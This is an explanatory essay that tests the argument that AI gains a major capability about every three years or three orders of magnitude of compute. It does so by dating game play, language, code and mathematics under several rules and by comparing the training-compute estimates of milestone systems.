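# Capability unlocks in machine learning: whether they can be defined, dated and counted

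## What is a capability unlock, and why count them?

A capability unlock is a broad kind of task that AI systems could not do usefully before some point and could do afterwards. Examples are playing Go at a champion's level and writing fluent prose. Some forecasters count unlocks to estimate how far AI still has to go. They list the large abilities that machine learning has gained since about 2010, work out how many years or how much computing power each one took, and apply that rate to the abilities still missing.

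Tamay Besiroglu made this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025. He and the other guest, Ege Erdil, had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and had just founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Patel asked them why remote work would take decades more to automate when AI had come so far in the two years since ChatGPT. Besiroglu's answer can be written as the following premises.

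1. Since AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, the computing power that goes into training the largest AI models has grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, which means by a factor of one to ten billion.
2. Over roughly the past ten years AI systems gained a few big capabilities: complex games such as Go, chess and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with coding and perhaps mathematics.
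3. A big capability has therefore arrived about once every three years, or once every three orders of magnitude of computing power.
4. A system able to match people at all remote work would need several more capabilities of this size.
5. Only three or four orders of magnitude of further growth remain before data centres, power supply and chip factories absorb a sizeable share of world output.

Besiroglu concluded that the missing capabilities might need far more computing power than the economy can keep adding. He said "maybe" at nearly every step and did not use his figures to calculate a date.

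Erdil put a system that could do everything a remote worker does at about 2045. Besiroglu told Patel to take five years or 20% off that, which gives a date close to 2040. Erdil's estimate had been moving. In early 2025, when he compared forecasts with Barnett in a conversation at Epoch AI, he gave about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, down from 40 in November 2023. By November 2026, when he was a researcher at Google DeepMind, his median for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

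### What the speakers thought was missing

Besiroglu named three candidates for the capabilities still to come: coherence over very long horizons, agency and autonomy, and full multimodal understanding. Coherence here means sticking to a plan throughout a task that takes a person a very long time. Agency means taking actions towards a goal in a setting that nobody has simplified beforehand, and multimodal understanding means making sense of images, sound and text together, as people do.

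Both guests expected these to be harder than mathematics because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution had a very long time to tune movement, perception and the pursuit of goals but almost none to tune chess or algebra, so the human standard in those last two fields is low and a machine can pass it early. Erdil's example at the time was a Claude model that got stuck for 48 hours in Mount Moon, a cave in the video game Pokémon Red, though it could probably have given a decent answer if asked how to get out.

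The guests also said what would change their minds. Besiroglu would have changed his views substantially if an AI system could download and finish any game on the online store Steam that was released after the system's training ended. An AI that could book a flight would have changed Erdil's views much less. He expected AI to manage that by the end of 2025, and he pointed out that even travel agents spend only a small part of their time on bookings.

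### Why count at all

Counting unlocks is a substitute for a trend line that nobody has. Erdil told Patel that no existing data series can be extrapolated to full automation. AI has automated so little of the economy that extending that trend would put full automation centuries away, which neither of Patel's guests believed. Erdil instead asked how many core competences AI needs before it has a very broad economic effect, and how many it had gained in the past 10 or 15 years.

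Researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. But Erdil (2025) pointed out in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in the same month as the podcast, that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. Instead of counting unlocks, he estimates when the annual revenue of the chip maker Nvidia would reach $20 trillion, his rough figure for what the world pays each year for work that people could do remotely. With steady exponential growth, that would take seven to eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, so his median estimate for full automation was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance that it comes within ten. His forecast therefore neither depends on the unlock argument nor supports it.

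Patel offered a rival trend. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued to 2030, AI systems could complete tasks that take a person a month or a year. Erdil answered that METR has to use compact, self-contained tasks with clear scoring, and that real research is seldom like that.

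### Training, compute and orders of magnitude

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. During training, when the model gets an example wrong, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

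The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pre-training is the longer and more expensive stage, in which the model spends weeks or months learning broad patterns from huge collections of text, images or sound. Post-training then refines the model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

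*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which took 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips 72 days.

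An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three make a thousand and nine make a billion. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months and a thousandfold in about five years.

Besiroglu's figure of three or four remaining orders of magnitude came, he said, from looking at specific constraints such as energy and chip production. Epoch AI's study shows how an analysis of that kind works. For each of four possible bottlenecks it estimated the largest training run that the supply would allow by 2030:

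| Bottleneck | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip manufacturing | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays inside the computation itself | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Epoch AI judged that training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electrical power would be the first limit reached. Such a run would be ten thousand times (four orders of magnitude) larger than its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Besiroglu instead counted from the biggest models of April 2025 and set his ceiling by the share of world output that people would be willing to spend, without fixing a date.

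### Capabilities and methods

A capability is something a system can do. A method is a technique for building systems, and a method breakthrough is a new technique that makes new capabilities possible. Capabilities and methods are easy to confuse because people often remember an advance by the name of the technique behind it. The transformer, the network design used in most of today's leading models, is a method. It uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that settle a sentence's meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits it with significant improvements in translation, other language processing, image recognition and speech recognition. These improvements might count as four entries in a list of capabilities, but a list of methods would include only the transformer.

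A single capability can also depend on many methods. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Patel thought the recipe seemed to take few resources, because the reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of total compute. Besiroglu argued that this last step was small because so much was already in place. Someone attempting it in 2015, he said, would have needed tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read) to give the model its knowledge, and ways of making it fast enough to train and use.

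Patel raised an idea from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who calls such changes "unhobblings". On that view, language models already have the intelligence they need, and developers hold them back by giving them too little context, too little time to think, or no training in the software that office workers use. If so, the remaining steps are easy adjustments, and counting them as new capabilities exaggerates how much is left to do. Besiroglu replied that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but training it on text would not have turned it into a general intelligence. Erdil added that researchers did try to apply AlphaZero's approach to mathematics, with poor results.

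Better methods can also substitute for compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, or 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. To account for such gains, researchers use "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations counts as one extra order of magnitude. Besiroglu's nine or ten orders of magnitude refer to compute without this adjustment. The difference matters more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs.

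The word "capability" is imprecise. Harding and Sharadin (2024) found in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the field was evaluating capabilities without having examined what it means for a model to have one. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. Defining an unlock also requires deciding how broad a kind of task must be and how well a system must do it. Patel suggested that winning at the strategy game StarCraft already showed agency over a meaningful stretch of time. Erdil would not count it, because the system worked only inside one narrow environment. Yet Besiroglu's first unlock consists of systems that mastered specific games.

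### Three meanings of "jump"

People who say that AI jumped ahead may mean any of three patterns. Suppose the best system's score on some test has been rising by two points a year. These invented series show what could happen from year 4 on.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
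| Threshold crossing (human champion scores 15) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |

In a level shift, the score jumps once and then resumes its old rate of growth. Here it jumps ten points in year 4, equal to five years of ordinary progress. In a slope change, the rate of growth rises permanently, here from two points a year to five, and there may be no single dramatic year. In a threshold crossing, the score keeps rising at the same two points a year and passes the human champion's score in year 4.

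By year 6 the level shift and the slope change have reached almost the same score, so they are hard to tell apart from the results alone. But if each pattern continues to year 12, the level shift reaches 40, the slope change 59 and the steady series 32.

Chess shows how much the date of a capability can depend on the threshold chosen. Erdil told Barnett that chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of compute growth and software improvement to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Any point in that range could count as the moment when machines learned to play chess, but the public remembers when they reached world-champion level.

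*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) draws three such lines along a single path of AI improvement in an industry. AI reaches adequacy when the industry could keep running, though poorly, with no people in it. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up. AI keeps improving between these lines, and years may separate them. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

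Besiroglu did not say which pattern he meant by an unlock, and his wording fits any of them.

### What kind of claim each premise makes

How much compute has grown and which capabilities have been gained are historical questions. Records can establish the growth in compute fairly directly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 machine learning models, going back to 1950. The list of capabilities also needs dates, and those depend on the decisions about breadth and usefulness described above.

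The rate of one unlock per three years is also historical, since it only divides one count by another. "One per three orders of magnitude" can be read the same way, as a ratio between two things that rose together. Besiroglu's conclusion depends on a causal claim that he didn't argue for at length. A shortage of compute delays the next capability only if growing compute brought about the earlier ones, either directly or by making new methods possible.

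The remaining two premises are predictions. One is that full automation of remote work requires several more capabilities as large as the earlier ones, and the other is that only three or four orders of magnitude of growth are left. Besiroglu connects them with an unstated assumption that the next unlocks will require about as much compute as the last ones did.

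## When did game play, fluent language, and code and mathematics arrive?

Besiroglu put years only on game play, and gave language and abstract reasoning in order but without dates. To date a capability, a forecaster first has to decide what counts as its arrival. There are at least five rules to choose from:

- First demonstration is the date when a research team shows a system doing some useful version of the task.
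- Parity with a typical person is the date when a system does as well as someone who has learned the task but does not excel at it.
- Parity with the best people is the date when a system matches champions or leading experts.
- Public availability is the date when anyone can use a system as good as the best-known early one, without an invitation.
- Reliable use in work is the date when people routinely use such systems in their jobs and get more done, or do it better.

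Parity with a typical person is often hard to date because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, developers test some programs only against experts. The comparison group also matters because most people cannot play Go or write a computer program, so almost any working system beats them.

### Game play

Machines that learn to play games predate the current period of AI. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM presented TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, training adjusted the network's previous estimate of its chance of winning towards its new one. TD-Gammon played almost as well as the best human players, but it could play only backgammon.

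IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did very little learning. Its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, and its engineers wrote most of the rules for judging them, with help from grandmasters. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, resigned the last game of his match against Deep Blue on 11 May 1997. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* describes this as a shock to people who thought top-level chess was beyond machines.

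A program can win one match without being the stronger player overall, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares Elo ratings. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score ten times as much. AI Impacts concludes that a program overtook the best human player in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated Rybka at 2902, above Kasparov's best rating of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same association's yearly lists but gives the date as 2005, with the program Shredder 9. The date when machines overtook the best chess players could therefore be 1997, 2005 or 2006.

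In December 2013 DeepMind, a London company, presented a neural network that learned to play seven Atari video games from screen pixels and the score. It beat an expert human player at three of them. By February 2015 DeepMind had extended the work to 49 games, and on more than half of these the system reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score. DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a new copy each time, so a copy trained on one game could not play another. The system scored almost no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

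DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go first from records of human games and then by playing itself. One network suggested moves, another judged positions, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date of top-level play. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would beat him in more than half. The argument is rough because results between programs do not carry over exactly to games against people, but it relies less on the outcome of one short match.

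AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It started from the rules alone, without human games, and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself. It beat the leading programs in all three. DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game, and the program needed an exact simulation of the rules to look ahead.

The video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder in some respects, because players act continuously and cannot see the whole map. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against the system for a few days, and it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games.

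DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, beat MaNa, a strong professional, by five games to none in December 2018. Many observers complained that it won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person could (Korzekwa 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). Korzekwa thought this was mostly correct, though a fair comparison was harder to make than it looked. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) credited AlphaStar with a "broadly high professional level" but noted that it compares less well if it is not allowed to give commands faster than a human.

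AlphaStar then played on the game's European servers in 2019. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, so about 135 accounts were at its level or higher. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) similarly reports that it beat 99.8% of players. AlphaStar therefore reached the professional level but did not overtake the best human players.

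Erdil's objection to StarCraft, that the system worked only inside one narrow environment, applies to all of these programs.

### Fluent language

In 2016 few people expected fluent language to come next. That year the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in Harvard Business Review of what AI could and could not do. The table, reproduced in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), does not include question answering, reading comprehension, programming or mathematics.

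OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write several more paragraphs of plausible English, but it often repeated itself or went off topic. OpenAI withheld the full version until November because it feared misuse.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights. It could take on a new task, such as correcting grammar, after reading a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI also asked people to distinguish news articles of about 200 words written by the model from ones written by journalists. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is fair evidence that GPT-3 matched a typical writer in style, but the readers were not checking whether the articles were true, and GPT-3 often invented facts. Until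 November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list to use it.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, from which many people date fluent AI, changed access more than ability. OpenAI had used people's ratings of the underlying model's answers to train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but it had been selling developers models trained in a similar way since January 2022. ChatGPT added a free web page where anyone could type a question.

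Evidence of usefulness at work came quickly. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which college-educated professionals using ChatGPT finished their tasks in 40% less time, with 18% higher quality. The tasks were short writing tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT became useful in 2023 than that it was reliable over a whole job.

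Parity with the best writers has no agreed date. Prose has no rating list or world championship, and skilled readers disagree about what makes it good.

### Code and mathematics

Codex, which OpenAI presented in July 2021, was a GPT model trained further on public code. A programmer described a short function in English and the model wrote it in Python. On OpenAI's set of 164 such problems, it solved 29% with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 70% of them. Most of the functions were a few lines long. GitHub put the model into Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and opened Copilot to everyone in June 2022.

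In February 2022 DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system performed about as well as the median entrant in online programming contests. In a conversation with Barnett, Erdil said that by early 2025 the leading models were among the best competitive programmers in the world, while five years earlier they had been worse than a programmer at the 5th percentile. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and automatic tests show whether an answer is right. Programming jobs are less clearly defined, and experiments on whether AI tools speed them up have had conflicting results. GitHub reported in 2023 that programmers with Copilot finished a set task about 56% faster, but in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

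Google's Minerva, of June 2022, was a language model with extra training on scientific papers and web pages that contain mathematics. It answered 50% of the questions in MATH, a benchmark of problems from school competitions, when it generated many solutions to each and gave the most common answer. In a small test of people on MATH problems, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. If the student loosely represents a typical person, Minerva was both the first demonstration of this capability and the first model to pass a typical person. The score counted only final answers, and some of the correct ones came from faulty reasoning.

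OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a step towards selection for the US Olympiad team, it averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 12%. Every answer in that exam is a whole number, so it too tested answers, not proofs.

Proofs followed in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote full solutions to five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contestants' time limit. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and five students had perfect scores, so the models did not yet match the best teenagers, let alone the best mathematicians.

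Research mathematics followed in 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine count of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

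The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026 Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, could not prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem, according to Howlett in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

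Volunteers took a day to verify the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers confirmed that the code's final theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the resulting proof. Two of those programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

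Crediting the result to an AI system takes some judgement. Torres reports that an expert guided Claude for months beforehand, although Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Williams considers it possible that the skill that solved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

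### The dates side by side

The dates below are for the first system in each family to meet each rule. The dates for games cover only systems that learned to play and appeared after 2010, the period Besiroglu had in mind. Public availability means that the public could use a system about as good as AlphaGo, GPT-3, Codex or o1.

| Dating rule | Games | Language | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
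| First demonstration | December 2013 (Atari) | February 2019 (GPT-2) | July 2021 (Codex) | June 2022 (Minerva) |
| Parity with a typical person | February 2015 (Atari) | May 2020 (GPT-3) | February 2022 (AlphaCode) | June 2022 (Minerva) |
| Parity with the best people | March 2016 (AlphaGo) | No agreed date | Early 2025 (contests) | November 2026 (Riemann hypothesis) |
| Public availability | May 2018 (ELF OpenGo) | November 2021 (GPT-3) | June 2022 (Copilot) | September 2024 (o1) |
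| Reliable use in work | 2019 (chess preparation) | 2023 (ChatGPT) | 2023, disputed | 2026 (research) |
| Spread | About 5½ years | At least 4 years | About 3½ years | About 4½ years |

Taken together as Besiroglu's single family, code and mathematics have a spread of more than five years.

Some of these entries are weak. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so the public had to wait for programs that copied its approach, such as ELF OpenGo, a free program from Facebook that beat professional players. Few jobs consist of playing games, and the 2019 entry is based on professional players learning from the machines. AI Impacts notes that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player in history, called AlphaZero a hero that year, and that commentators saw its style in his play. The 2026 entry for mathematics is based on work at or near AI companies.

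The starting point for games is also a choice. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first draughts program to 1951, and including that program increases the spread for games to 68 years. The boundaries between families are also a choice. Erdil remarked to Patel that chess and Go are themselves complex reasoning tasks, which would put the start of the reasoning family in the 1950s as well.

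Besiroglu's window of 2015 to 2020 fits the victories over champions in Go and Dota 2. But dating by victories over champions gives no date for language and puts code nine years after games. The other four rules put the three families in the order he gave, with average gaps of roughly two to four years, so his estimate of about three years is reasonable for this list if one rule is used throughout. Mixing the rules can produce almost any gap. More than nine years passed between the first Atari results and the use of ChatGPT in work, while professional chess players were learning from AlphaZero in the same year that GPT-2 appeared, which leaves no gap between games and language.

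### How long AI took to cross the human range

The gap between typical and expert performance has been much wider in some tasks than in others. AI Impacts studied five cases, defining the human range as beginners to the best people it could find data for. The fifth case, after the games already described, was recognising objects in photographs (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

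| Task | Beginner level | Top of the range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level) | About 21 years |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The early dates are uncertain. The chess figure for 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and the starting point for StarCraft comes from private conversations with people who write programs for it. The final dates depend on definitions. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had earlier said that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to passing Kasparov. Counting from 1957 to Deep Blue's win gives 40 years, and counting until the ratings also put programs ahead adds the other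 nine.

Image classification is the exception, though its human range is the least certain of the five. For the beginner level, AI Impacts had five people sort the pictures, and their median error rate was 19%. For the top level, it used the better of two trained annotators in an earlier study, who had an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and the best system had reached 4.5% by 2015. People don't generally train for years to classify photographs, so someone who did might have outperformed the systems for longer.

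*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, used the slow cases to argue against the popular idea that the distance from a dull person to a genius is tiny on the full scale of intelligence, and that AI will therefore cross it almost instantly. It also warned that the cases it knew best were board games. The record since suggests the warning was justified. Competitive programming took about five years by Erdil's account, and in mathematics four and a half years separate Minerva from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those crossings are closer in duration to image classification than to chess, although they rely on different kinds of tests.

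Erdil measured the same distance, from club player to world champion, in resources instead of years, and estimated it at five orders of magnitude. In his conversation with Barnett, he gave the two players' ratings as 1200 and 2800, and used the gap to support the evolutionary argument behind Moravec's paradox. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, yet some people play chess as if they had 100,000 times the resources of others. By contrast, the fastest sprinters are only about twice as fast over 100 metres as mediocre ones, according to AI Impacts.

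The estimate also shows how little any one step stands out. Going from 1200 to 2800 is a gain of 1,600 points, so if progress was even, each tenfold improvement added 320. The Elo formula gives the share of points that a player with a lead of *d* should score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

Each tenfold improvement produced a program with a rating lead of 320 over the one before it, which means it should take about 86% of the points between them. There were five such steps in a row, and any of them could count as the arrival of machine chess.

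The choice of threshold matters more when progress is slow. If a system gains *r* points a year, raising the threshold by *w* points delays the date by *w*/*r* years. Between the 800-rated program of 1957 and Rybka in 2006, chess programs gained about 43 points a year, so raising the threshold by 200 points, the difference between a good amateur and a slightly better one, delays the date by almost five years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* first lists a program rated 1631 in 1984, which implies gains of about 31 points a year before then and 58 afterwards. At those rates, the same 200 points delay the date by six and a half years in the early period and three and a half in the later one. In image classification, by contrast, changing the threshold within the range between the untrained volunteers and the expert annotator moves the date by at most three years.

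For this reason, progress in Go can look either sudden or gradual. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) observes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion in six months, but had needed twenty years to get there from a level below that of children playing with a heavy handicap. AlphaGo was a real leap after those years of slower progress. A forecaster who sets the bar at professional play would say the capability arrived suddenly in 2016, but a decent amateur game is harder to date because programs approached that level gradually over the preceding decades.

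## Did more compute bring each capability about?

Besiroglu's conclusion depends on whether growth in compute caused the earlier capabilities. If it did, each capability should have used more compute than the one before, and more compute should raise ability even when nothing else changes. If methods and data were the main cause, some systems should have gained ability without using more compute.

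### How much compute the milestone systems used

Developers often don't publish the total, so researchers have to estimate it, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. For an older model they can count the arithmetic. AlexNet needed about 0.72 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one picture. That makes 1.44 billion operations. Training takes about three times as many, because the learning algorithm also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. AlexNet's designers ran through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times:

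3 × (1.44 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

For recent models whose design is secret, outsiders estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they probably reached. The estimate for xAI's Grok 3 in the data table *Compute-intensive models*, for example, starts from how long a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips ran.

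Most of the compute figures below come from Epoch AI. Grok 3, which could reason step by step before answering, represents the early reasoning models because OpenAI has not published a compute figure for o1.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Published design |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Over 10<sup>23</sup> | Mostly simulated games |
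| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Probably leaves out simulated games |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Estimate, training time unpublished |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Published by OpenAI |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Published by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Estimate, range 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
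| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Estimate from cluster size and time |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | Under 10<sup>26</sup> | Upper limit given by Anthropic |

The AlphaZero figure, from a table by Epoch AI, looks far too small for the hardware. It probably covers only chess, and only the 64 chips that trained the network. Each of those chips could do about 180 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, they would do 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in the nine hours that AlphaZero spent learning chess, which matches the figure. DeepMind also used 5,000 older chips to generate games, and each could do about 92 trillion operations a second. Including them makes the total about 40 times larger, or 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

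The estimate for AlphaGo Zero does include the simulated games. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, as the first models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. OpenAI's 2018 study *AI and Compute* estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, or roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

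### Are the capabilities three orders of magnitude apart?

The answer depends on which system represents game play. The table gives the distances in orders of magnitude, using GPT-3 to represent language and Grok 3 to represent reasoning.

| System chosen for games | AlexNet to games | Games to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, training chips only | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| AlphaZero, with simulated games | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
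| OpenAI Five | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Every row starts with AlexNet and ends with Grok 3, so its gaps add up to about nine orders of magnitude. The average for three capabilities is therefore about three, wherever the middle ones fall. Besiroglu's ratio is a correct average, but only the first row has gaps of roughly that size, and that row leaves out most of the computing that AlphaZero needed.

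AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of compute, within about a factor of two, but AlphaGo Zero learned a single board game while GPT-3 could write news articles. Their capabilities differed because most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing simulated games and most of GPT-3's went into predicting text. By 2017, DeepMind had shown that a company could pay for a training run of this size, and Google researchers published the transformer in June of that year. The compute for a model like GPT-3 was therefore available almost three years before GPT-3. Developers still lacked the experience of building smaller models of this kind, and they did not have good evidence that such a large language model would be worth the cost.

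Code doesn't fit the rule any better. OpenAI trained Codex from a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion weights, and reported that each of the two training stages took hundreds of petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.) The total was probably near 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the first good demonstration of programming took less compute than the full GPT-3 did a year earlier.

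Choosing the first demonstration of each capability also gives uneven gaps in compute. *AI and Compute* put DeepMind's Atari network at about 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, six orders of magnitude below GPT-2. Codex is about one order of magnitude above GPT-2. Minerva started from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights trained on 780 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for PaLM, a little under two orders of magnitude above Codex.

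The last gap in the table is the closest to Besiroglu's figure, but it depends on the choice of Grok 3. If o1 took about as much compute as GPT-4, it took only 1.8 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3.

### How fast training compute has grown

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of machine learning into three eras in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Before about 2010, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In the deep learning era that followed, it doubled about every six months. The large-scale era began in late 2015, when companies started to train some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. The compute used to train these very large models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

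Epoch AI revised this account in 2024, using three times as many estimates. It found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). Among models in the top ten by compute at their release, growth was 5.3-fold a year (4.9 to 5.7). After 2018, growth in this top-ten group slowed to about fourfold a year.

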